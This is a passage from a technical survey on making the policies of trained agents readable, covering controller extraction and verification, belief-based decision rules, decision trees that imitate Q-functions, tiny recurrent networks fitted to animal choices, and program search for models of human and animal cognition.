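| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
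| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On the large problems, SAYNT could explore only a small part of the possible beliefs and mostly fell back on a policy without memory. Lexpop did much better, and replacing its network with a controller lowered its performance only slightly. On evade-n17, the controller with discrete memory had three nodes and reached the goal with probability 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the network and 0.58 for SAYNT. On rocks-16, SAYNT did clearly better. Nearly all of Lexpop's shortfall came from training, because the network itself scored −48.17 and the extracted controller scored −48.70.

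The controllers with discrete memory all had three nodes because Hudák and colleagues set that limit. Three nodes were almost enough to match the network's value, but this doesn't show that the network had learned three concepts. The merging method determines the number of nodes itself, and its controllers averaged 20 nodes on maze-10 and four on evade-n17.

### One policy for many environments

Extraction becomes harder when one policy must work in many environments. Hudák and colleagues tested Lexpop on families of POMDPs that share the same states, actions and observations but have different transitions or rewards. They score a controller by its value in the environment where it performs worst. After extracting each controller, Lexpop finds that environment exactly, adds it to the training set and trains the network further.

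In a family of 3,200 drone problems, Lexpop's controllers succeeded with probability 0.59 in the worst case. The rival method, which improves a controller directly by calculating gradients over the complete model, achieved 0.01. Hudák and colleagues had to limit the rival method's controllers to one node because its calculations were too slow for larger ones. The rival method did better in two of the smaller families. The worst-case performance of Lexpop's drone controllers was much lower when it trained on environments chosen at random instead of the worst ones.

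In avoid-large, a family of 7,056 problems, the gap between the network and its controllers widened as the network improved. The network was scored only on its training environments, while the controllers were scored on the worst environment in the whole family, so some gap was to be expected. But the controllers also fell behind on the training environments alone.

To find the cause of the gap, Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete layers from the surrogate network so that it carried a continuous hidden state. The network then matched the original policy, so they attribute the gap to the controller's limited memory rather than its training. An agent facing a family of environments has to work out which environment it is in as well as its current state, so it has more to remember. The controller was limited to ten nodes, and the experiment does not show how many would have been enough.

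### Does small mean readable?

The number of nodes is a poor measure of how much a person would have to read, because a controller needs an entry for each combination of node and observation, as the table shows.

| Controller | Nodes | Observations | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger problem | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Pong, from Koul and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| maze-10, from Lexpop | 3 | 22 | 66 |
| rocks-16, from Lexpop | 3 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
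| evade-n17, from Lexpop | 3 | 158,000 | 474,000 |

A person could study all 66 entries in the table for maze-10. Reading the table for evade-n17 at one entry per second would take five and a half days, and each entry contains up to seven action probabilities and three probabilities for the next node. Many entries may follow the same pattern or cover situations that never arise, so a much shorter description could exist, perhaps as a tree or a formula, but the controller does not include one.

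The Pong machine is small partly because a neural network does the difficult work of sorting the screens into ten symbols. A reader who does not know what these symbols mean cannot understand the machine's 30 entries. Minimisation makes the machine even harder to understand when it merges unrelated situations. Danesh and colleagues learned more from a Pong machine with 384 states than from a minimised one with only a few.

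A reader also needs to know what each node represents. In the tiger controller, each node stands for a difference between two counts, and knowing this makes the table easy to follow. Lexpop's nodes have no labels and are trained only to help reproduce the agent's actions, so a node could combine a fact about the environment with a record of what the agent did last. When the memory update is random, a reader who knows the full history may still not know which node the controller is in.

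Exact verification doesn't require any of this understanding. The value of 0.84 on evade-n17 follows from the controller's table and the transition probabilities, just as 1.22 followed from the three equations for the tiger problem. From it, an engineer can learn how often the controller will succeed if the model is correct, but not what the controller does in an unfamiliar situation or why it fails in the other 16% of cases. A model checker can help explain the failures by identifying where they begin, as in Carr and colleagues' method, but someone still has to work out what those cases have in common.

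### Matching the network on every history

A verified value applies only to the controller, not to the network it came from. An engineer who replaces the network with the controller can rely on that value without knowing how closely the two agree. But anyone using the controller to explain the network needs to know its fidelity, and a similar value is weak evidence of that. For example, Danesh and colleagues' pruned Pong machine scored 21, the same as the original, although it no longer responded to the ball.

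Comparing actions is a better test than comparing scores, but it covers only the histories in the sample. A sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of missing a situation that arises in one episode out of 10,000. One rare situation can matter a lot, as it did for the Breakout machine that never pressed the fire button.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied a case where fidelity can be proved for every input. Their networks learned to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited grid. The training data recorded what an expert program read and did at each step, but not its internal states. After training on binary numbers of up to three digits, several networks could add numbers of 5,000 digits, which can take 50 million correct actions in a row.

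Even so, such tests cannot rule out every wrong controller. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state controller (the correct one has 11) that matches the expert's every action on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can compute, for any two controllers of this kind, an input length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs.

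This impossibility depends on the unlimited grid. If two deterministic controllers have m and n nodes and share a fixed set of observations, any difference between them must appear within m + n − 1 observations. A computer can therefore compare two small controllers completely. A network stored in a computer also has a finite number of hidden states, but far too many to check. A hidden state made of 32 numbers of 32 bits each can take up to 2¹⁰²⁴ values.

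Papazov and colleagues dealt with this by extracting discrete controllers from their networks. One of their methods groups hidden states within a distance ε of each other. If the groups lead to contradictory transitions, it halves ε and tries again. They proved that eight extracted controllers match the expert programs on every valid input. The proofs go through each program stage by stage and show that every step keeps the controller and the program in agreement. They could do this because they already knew the right algorithm, whereas Lexpop has only the network to compare its controllers with.

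The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under further assumptions. In some of the networks, the hidden state is a set of weights over possible nodes, and it should stay close to giving one node all the weight. Let ε now be the largest total departure from this, ρ the largest rounding error in an action's score, and μ the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when one node has all the weight. The network always chooses the same action as the controller if:

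μ > ε + 2ρ

For example, a lead of 0.9 is safe if the departure never exceeds 0.1 and rounding errors are tiny. Papazov and colleagues found experimental support for this assumption but did not prove it for every input. For networks with other kinds of hidden state, they assume that new runs will never change the extracted machine. In one test, the machine stopped changing after 23 runs. This is strong evidence for that network, but a longer or rarer input could still change the machine.

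## Can its decisions be written as a tree, a formula or a condition on beliefs?

A decision rule is easiest to write down when we know the belief. In the tiger problem, the belief is a single number, b, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A policy only has to divide the range from 0 to 1 into regions and assign an action to each. Problems with more states or more steps can need much longer rules, even if the agent has an exact belief. Researchers who study a trained network or a person must also find out which quantities the decisions depend on. They have tried trees that imitate networks, networks small enough to read, and automatic searches for short programs.

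### Values made of straight lines

Suppose the tiger agent has only one action left. As functions of b, the expected rewards are:

open the right-hand door: 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100

open the left-hand door: 10(1 − b) − 100b = 10 − 110b

listen: −1

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against b, and the value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point. Opening the right-hand door beats listening when 110b − 100 > −1, or b > 0.9. By symmetry, opening the left-hand door is best when b < 0.1. The rule for the last step is therefore to open a door if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.9, and otherwise to listen.

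With more steps left, the agent chooses between conditional plans. Each plan has a first action, a, and a shorter plan to follow after each possible observation. If the underlying state is s, the plan has a fixed expected total reward:

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Σₒ O(o | s′, a) αₒ(s′)

Here αₒ gives the values of the shorter plan that follows observation o. An agent that is unsure of the state expects the average of these totals, weighted by its belief. This average is again linear in the belief, and the agent picks the best plan, so for any finite number of steps the optimal value is the maximum of linear functions:

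V(b) = max over plans of Σₛ b(s) α(s)

The lists of numbers α are called α-vectors. A maximum of straight lines curves upwards towards the ends, where the agent is nearly certain, which is why it can be worth giving up some immediate reward to gain information.

With two steps left in the version of the tiger problem that ends when a door opens, and a discount factor of 0.75, the agent has 11 possible plans: it can open either door now, or listen and then take any of the three actions for each possible growl. One plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door if the growl comes from the left and listen again if it doesn't. This plan is worth −1 + 0.75 × (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1) = 5.26 if the tiger is on the left, and −1 + 0.75 × (−0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 1) = −12.89 if it is on the right. Opening the right-hand door immediately is better only when b is above 0.948. This threshold is higher than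 the 0.9 that applies with one step left because the agent now has time to act on another growl.

Only five of the 11 plans are best for at least one belief, and the rule for the first action still needs just two thresholds. However, an observer might not be able to find those thresholds. An agent that starts from even odds and only listens moves between beliefs such as 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97, so a threshold of 0.87 produces the same behaviour as one of 0.95.

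### Why a known belief may not give a short rule

If the problem continues after a door opens, the number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps. There are three one-step plans. A two-step plan consists of a first action and a one-step plan to follow each of the two possible growls, so there are 3 × 3² = 27 of them. There are 3 × 27² = 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans.

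Planners can discard plans that are not the best for any belief, but many may remain. Each α-vector also has one number per state, so a single vector would have about 520,000 numbers in the drone problem on which Hudák and colleagues tested their controllers. In *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP Policies*, Laforest, Buffet and colleagues (2025) consider α-vectors no more readable in practice than a tree that branches on every possible history.

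The length of a rule depends on the structure of the problem as well as its size. With five doors and one tiger, the last-step rule is still to open the door most likely to be safe if that probability exceeds 0.9. If each door had its own reward and penalty, the rule would need five thresholds for choosing between a door and listening, and ten comparisons between pairs of doors. With longer plans, each comparison can involve the probability of every state:

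choose plan 1 over plan 2 if Σₛ b(s) (α₁(s) − α₂(s)) > 0

Someone who had decoded the exact belief from a network would still need all these weights to work out what the agent does.

### Describing a policy by features of the belief

Laforest and colleagues try to shorten such rules by replacing the full belief with the probabilities of simple statements, such as "the treasure is on this square". A statement can combine several facts with "and" or "or". A statement's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is true.

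Their example has two unseen features, which we can think of as switches, x and y. The agent earns a reward when both are in the same position. It can check whether they match, flip x, or do nothing, and at the start all four combinations are equally likely. The best policy is to check first and flip x if the switches differ. Each switch has a 0.5 probability of being on before the check and after it, whatever the result, so the agent can't choose its action using the probabilities for single switches, but it can using the probability that both are on.

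| What the agent knows | Probability that both switches are on | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The switches differ | 0 | Flip x |
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | Check |
| The switches match | 0.5 | Do nothing |

To apply this to larger problems, Laforest and colleagues take a near-optimal policy from a planner and list every belief it can reach within 100 steps. For each belief, they calculate the probability of each chosen statement, then check whether any beliefs with identical probabilities require different actions. If none do, they fit a decision tree that tests one probability at a time. Alternatively, they look for weights that score the actions so that an optimal action always scores highest.

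The method was tested on Minesweeper, the code-breaking game Mastermind, a treasure hunt among monsters, and a rover that samples rocks. Statements about single facts were enough in almost every case, failing in only 0.72% of the Mastermind problems. Suitable weights also existed for nearly all the policies. Trees that used statements about up to three facts were about as small as finite-state controllers, and smaller on Minesweeper.

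These trees lose no accuracy on the listed beliefs, because Laforest and colleagues expanded them until they matched the policy exactly. However, the problems had at most a few hundred reachable beliefs, and the size of the trees grew roughly in proportion to that number. A rule that captured a general principle would grow more slowly. The agent must also keep calculating the probabilities from a model of the environment, whereas a finite-state controller only looks up its next node. Laforest and colleagues did not test whether people found the trees easier to understand.

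The tree describes the planner's policy because the planner acts on the belief, which a recurrent network might not do. For example, the tiger agent that waits for two matching growls in a row keeps listening after a single growl on the right, but opens the left-hand door after growls on the left, right and right, in that order. The belief is the same in both cases, so no rule based on it can reproduce both choices. Checking a network for conflicting actions could therefore show that it uses something other than the belief.

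### When the belief leaves the choice open

Kuhn poker has some equally short conditions. Under the earlier rule, an agent holding the queen calls a bet if the opponent bluffs with more than a third of its jacks. Written as a condition on the belief, the rule is to call if q, the probability that the opponent holds the jack, is greater than 0.25.

This rule is best against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. An opponent who adapts can exploit an agent that always folds the queen by bluffing with every jack, and can respond to an agent that always calls by never bluffing. To find a safe rule, let c be the probability that the agent calls with a queen. An opponent with the jack loses one chip by not betting. If the opponent bluffs, the agent is equally likely to hold the queen or the king, and always calls with the king, so the bluff is worth:

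0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × ((1 − c) × 1 + c × (−2)) = −0.5 − 1.5c

This equals −1 when c is one third, so the agent should call with a queen a third of the time. The opponent then gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

An opponent who always bets with the king should bluff with a third of jacks. Then q is exactly 0.25, and calling and folding have the same expected payoff, so the agent's belief does not determine its action. "Call with a third of queens" is a short, complete rule, but the fraction comes from the opponent's incentives, so someone who knew only the agent's belief and payoffs could not derive it. A tree with a single action at each leaf could express this rule only if it also had a random number as an input.

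### Trees that imitate a Q-function

Researchers can train a tree to imitate a trained network's Q-values when they have no simple description of its policy. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) introduced one such method, the Linear Model U-Tree. The tree sorts situations with a series of tests, such as whether a velocity is above some value, and each leaf contains a linear formula for the Q-value. The older Continuous U-Tree has a constant at each leaf instead, according to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

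In the last step of the tiger problem, the value as a function of the belief consists of three straight lines, so a tree with linear formulas in its leaves needs only three leaves to reproduce it exactly. A tree with constant leaves needs 21 to stay within 0.5 of the correct value everywhere. But a linear formula is harder to read than a constant, especially if it has dozens of terms.

The training data can come from the network's own training or from "active play", in which the trained network acts in the environment and the tree learns from the network's Q-values. The survey describes two measures of success. Fidelity is how closely the tree's predictions match the network's, and play performance is how closely the tree's average reward matches the network's. In three environments, the Linear Model U-Tree came closer to the network's play performance than five other kinds of tree did. The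 2018 paper also reports a difference between matching a network's play and matching its function.

The size of a Q-value error doesn't determine whether it changes the chosen action. At even odds, with one step left, opening a door in the tiger problem is worth −45 and listening is worth −1. A tree that overestimated the value of opening by 20 would still listen. When b is 0.91, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.1, so underestimating it by 1.2 would make the tree listen instead. That mistake would reduce the expected reward by only 1.1, so a tree could make it often and still collect nearly as much reward as the network.

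In *Data-Driven Action-Value Functions for Evaluating Players in Professional Team Sports*, Liu (2020) applied these trees to ice hockey and soccer. The trees imitate networks that use recurrent layers to summarise the game so far and estimate each team's chance of scoring the next goal. Liu used the trees to extract rules and to measure which features of the game most influenced the value of an action, such as a shot.

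Liu measured fidelity as the root mean squared error on test data, which can hide large errors in rare situations. A tree that was wrong by 0.2 about the chance of scoring in 1% of events, and exactly right in the rest, would have an error of only 0.02. Liu also varied the minimum number of samples in each leaf of an ordinary regression tree. A higher minimum gives a smaller tree that is easier to read but treats more situations alike.

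These networks estimate what tends to follow a shot in recorded games, so even a perfect imitation of one would not reveal a hockey player's decision rule. A tree might show that shots from a certain area are valuable, but the player may have shot because a teammate was covered or time was running out.

### Why not train the tree directly?

A tree trained to imitate a network may not be the best tree for the task, because it might use its few tests to copy details of the network's behaviour that hardly affect the reward. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) studied training a tree on reward from the start instead. They used a framework from 2021 in which the learning agent cannot see the state directly. The agent can either take an ordinary action or ask a question, such as whether its horizontal position, x,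 is at most 1. The answer narrows the range of positions it might be in. After each ordinary action, the agent forgets the answers and starts again.

If the agent's choices depend only on the current ranges, its questions form the internal nodes of a decision tree and its actions form the leaves. The designer sets the reward for each question, ζ, to control the size of the tree. Kohler and colleagues point out that this setup turns a fully observable task into a POMDP, which the agent has to solve without memory.

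They tested this on a grid of four squares with the goal at the bottom right. An optimal tree needs only one question, whether x is at most 1. If it is, the agent goes right, and otherwise it goes down. But before its first question, the agent has the same information in every square. The value of going down at that point depends on which square the agent is likely to be in, which depends on the policy it has followed. When the policy changes, the values of all the agent's choices can change too, which makes Q-learning's estimates less reliable.

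For values of ζ between 0 and 1, the one-question tree is the best deterministic policy. Kohler and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times for each of 100 values of ζ in this range. Most often the algorithms learned a tree with no questions, which repeats the same action everywhere. When ζ was 0.5, Q-learning learned such a tree in nearly all 100 runs. In a wider search over training settings, Q-learning found the best tree 3% of the time, whereas it found the best policy 50% of the time when it had access to the state. Algorithms that had access to the state only during training did somewhat better.

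To check that partial observability was the cause, Kohler and colleagues used a task in which the next state is random and does not depend on the action. The agent's past choices then reveal nothing about where it is, and the problem becomes equivalent to a fully observable one. The same kinds of algorithm consistently learned the best tree for this task. They recommend imitation, or methods that fix the shape of the tree in advance. Their evidence comes from very small problems and simple algorithms, but failure on a task with only four squares suggests that larger tasks would also be difficult.

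Their trees also use only the current state as input. When the task itself is partially observable, a tree needs some summary of the history. Laforest and colleagues' trees receive this summary as probabilities from a belief filter, which tracks the history for them.

### Networks small enough to read

Another approach is to fit a network so small that people can inspect everything it does. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted recurrent networks to the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people. In one task, a monkey chooses between two options that give a reward with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the better option changes without warning. The network receives the monkey's last choice and its result, and predicts the next choice.

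In the animal tasks, networks with one to four units, small enough to interpret, predicted choices about as well as larger networks. They also outperformed over 30 existing models, including models of an ideal Bayesian learner, though sometimes only by a small margin.

The memory of a one-unit network is a single number, which determines L, the log-odds of choosing option 1 over option 2. Each trial has four possible outcomes, because the monkey chooses one of two options and is either rewarded or not. Ji-An and colleagues could therefore draw the network's whole rule as four curves, one for each outcome, showing how much L changes from each starting value.

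These curves can distinguish between kinds of learner. For a Bayesian learner, a reward from option 1 multiplies the odds that option 1 is better by 0.7/0.3, which adds 0.85 to the log-odds. No reward from option 2 multiplies those odds by the same amount, (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.7). A Bayesian learner should therefore have the same curve for both outcomes. The network fitted to one monkey had different curves, and unrewarded choices moved L towards zero. The monkey behaved more like a simple learner that adjusts the value of an option after each reward.

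A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices also showed a pattern that existing models had missed. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and each unrewarded choice moves the chosen value a fifth of the way to its target. The chosen value falls to 0.56 if the target is the other option's value, and to 0.48 if the target is zero. Ji-An and colleagues wrote the drift towards the other option's value as a formula and added it to a standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network did.

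Despite their small memory, the networks with one or two units had 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with two to ten in the existing models, and they needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform them. Training a large network on many subjects and then training a small one to imitate it for an individual reduced the requirement to 350 trials for one mouse. Human tasks with more options required five to 20 units. That is too many to plot as curves, so Ji-An and colleagues summarised those networks with linear approximations.

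They also applied the method to a larger network that had learned a two-stage choice task from reward. Earlier researchers had concluded from its behaviour that it planned with a model of the task, but its curves looked more like those of a Bayesian learner. The match was not exact, because the same outcome from the same value of L could lead to slightly different changes depending on what had happened earlier. An exact Bayesian learner would make the same change each time. This fits Mikulik and colleagues' finding that trained networks keep more of the history than the task requires.

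### Networks with separate variables

The units of an ordinary recurrent network usually influence each other, which makes it hard to say what each one does. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), gave every memory variable z its own small update network. This network supplies a target u and a weight w:

new z = (1 − w) × old z + w × u

A simple reward learner fits this form. If it values an option at 0.5, receives a reward of 1 and has a learning rate of 0.3, the new value is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

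Miller and colleagues also made it costly for the network to use information. Each variable, and each input to an update, passes through a "bottleneck" that multiplies it by a number m and adds random noise with variance v. The penalty is the divergence of the result from pure noise with a variance of 1:

½ × (v + m²z² − 1 − ln v)

If m is 0 and v is 1, the bottleneck carries no information and the penalty is zero. If m is 1 and the noise variance v is 0.01, the penalty for passing on a value of 1 is 2.31. A setting called β controls how heavily these penalties weigh against prediction accuracy, so a higher β tends to shut more bottlenecks.

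Miller and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial learners whose rules they knew, using 500,000 choices from each. One learner kept a separate value for each of two options. The network learned to use two of its five variables, and each changed only after the learner chose the corresponding option. The other learner tracked its average reward and used it to adjust a preference between the options. The network recovered this structure too, including that the average affected the preference but not the reverse.

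When fitted to choices by 20 rats, networks with a low β predicted those choices about as well as an LSTM and slightly better than the best human-designed model. But the rule they learned depended on β. For one rat, the highest of three settings gave a single variable that mixed seeking rewards with repeating past choices. The middle setting added a second, slower variable for repeating choices. The lowest added a third that changed very slowly and influenced how the other two were updated. The number of variables therefore partly reflects how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up.

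Miller and colleagues caution that a fitted network need not correspond to what happens in the rat's brain. A close fit to behaviour does not always show which mechanism produced it, as with the game-playing programs that Rahmani and colleagues studied.

Data from outside the task can help show how an animal makes decisions. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce behaviour in a cognitive task, including the characteristic errors. The networks' activity correctly predicted some general features of recordings from macaque brains. This is better evidence about the animal than a close fit to its choices would be, but several mechanisms could still produce the same general features.

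### Searching for a program

Other researchers search for formulas directly. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes a system that fits recurrent networks to behaviour as part of a search for short equations. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write and revise programs that predict choices. For each of three species, the best programs predicted choices better than the leading models designed by people.

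Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended this work with a system called DataDIVER. It first searches for the program that best predicts the choices, however complicated, and then for simpler programs whose accuracy stays above a set minimum. Kasenberg and colleagues measured simplicity with Halstead effort, which combines the length of a program with how densely it uses operations and variables.

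The researchers applied DataDIVER to five sets of choices by people, monkeys, rats and flies. The most accurate programs performed about as well as recurrent networks on average, but on the human data they were 0.9 percentage points worse on a measure of the probability they gave to each choice. The table shows the results of simplifying these programs. The second column gives the minimum share of the improvement over an existing model that a program had to keep during the search.

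| Program | Improvement kept | Halstead effort, compared with the most accurate program | How well the researchers could understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | – | 100% | Too long and repetitive to interpret easily |
| High minimum | At least 90% | 30% | Often not fully |
| Medium minimum | At least 75% | 14% | Fully, with moderate effort |
| Low minimum | At least 50% | 10% | Readily |

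The easy-to-read programs therefore lost as much as half of the improvement. Even so, 54 of the 58 programs predicted significantly better than the existing models on subjects not used in the search. Halstead effort is only a rough guide to readability, because replacing every meaningful variable name with a random one doesn't change it. In DataDIVER, a language model rewrites the simplified programs to make them clearer without changing what they do.

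In the human data, people chose repeatedly between four options that paid 1 to 100 points. One program for these data has an unusual rule that sets the value of the chosen option to its latest reward and moves the values of the other three towards the average of recent rewards. Suppose a person receives 80 points and then 50 from the same option. A standard learner with a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5 would now give the option a value of 57.5, which is still raised by the earlier 80. In the program, the option's value is 50, and the 80 points have instead raised the values of the other three.

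The program therefore predicts that the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it. The data also supported another rule's prediction that after a long run of the same choice, a single different choice would erase the tendency to go back.

Unlike an embedding or an accuracy score, these rules make predictions about specific situations. But the checks used the same collection of data as the search, so they mainly confirm that the programs describe a real pattern in those choices. Kasenberg and colleagues call the programs candidate hypotheses about the mind and suggest testing them in new experiments or with brain recordings.

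### People in one-off games

A study of simpler games measures more clearly how much accuracy a readable formula loses. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games. In each game, two players choose between two actions at the same time, and a table shows the payoffs for each combination. Players received no feedback and had a new opponent every time, so the models needed no recurrent memory.

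The researchers trained an ordinary neural network to predict how many people would choose each action, then compared it with more readable models. They scored each model by "completeness", where 0% means predicting no better than random choice and 100% means predicting as well as the network.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds perfectly to the other | 24% |
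| Formula with limited reasoning, noise and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Two levels of reasoning, with noise that varies between games | 96% |
| All the main quantities vary between games | 97% |

Limited reasoning works in levels. Suppose action A yields 40 if the opponent plays C and 10 if the opponent plays D, while action B always yields 20. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent picks at random, so A yields 25 on average and looks better than B. A level-2 player works out what a level-1 opponent would do. If D always earns that opponent more, the level-2 player expects D and chooses B.

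The formula then allows for mistakes. If EU is the expected benefit of an action, the probability of choosing A is:

p(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−η × (EU(A) − EU(B))))

A lower η means noisier choices. If A is better by 2, people choose it 88% of the time when η is 1, but only 60% when η is 0.2.

In the formula with 82% completeness, η is the same in every game. To reach 96%, Zhu and colleagues used neural networks to set both η and the amount of noise players expect in their opponents' choices for each game. Most of the formula is still readable, but it doesn't show why one game has a higher η than another. The researchers therefore looked for features of the games that predicted η, such as how many steps of reasoning a game requires and how unequal its payoffs are, and combined them into an index of complexity.

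In a test on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants, people took longer over games with a higher index and felt less sure of their choices. Their choices in these games also depended less on which action had the higher expected benefit. The index's correlation with uncertainty was 0.24, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between games in how unsure people felt.

The formula also describes groups of people. Each game had about 39 choices, and the models predicted the share of people who chose each action. If 60% choose A, every person might have a 60% chance of choosing it, or 60% of people might always choose it and the rest never. The formula fits both cases equally well, even though individual players would follow different rules in each.
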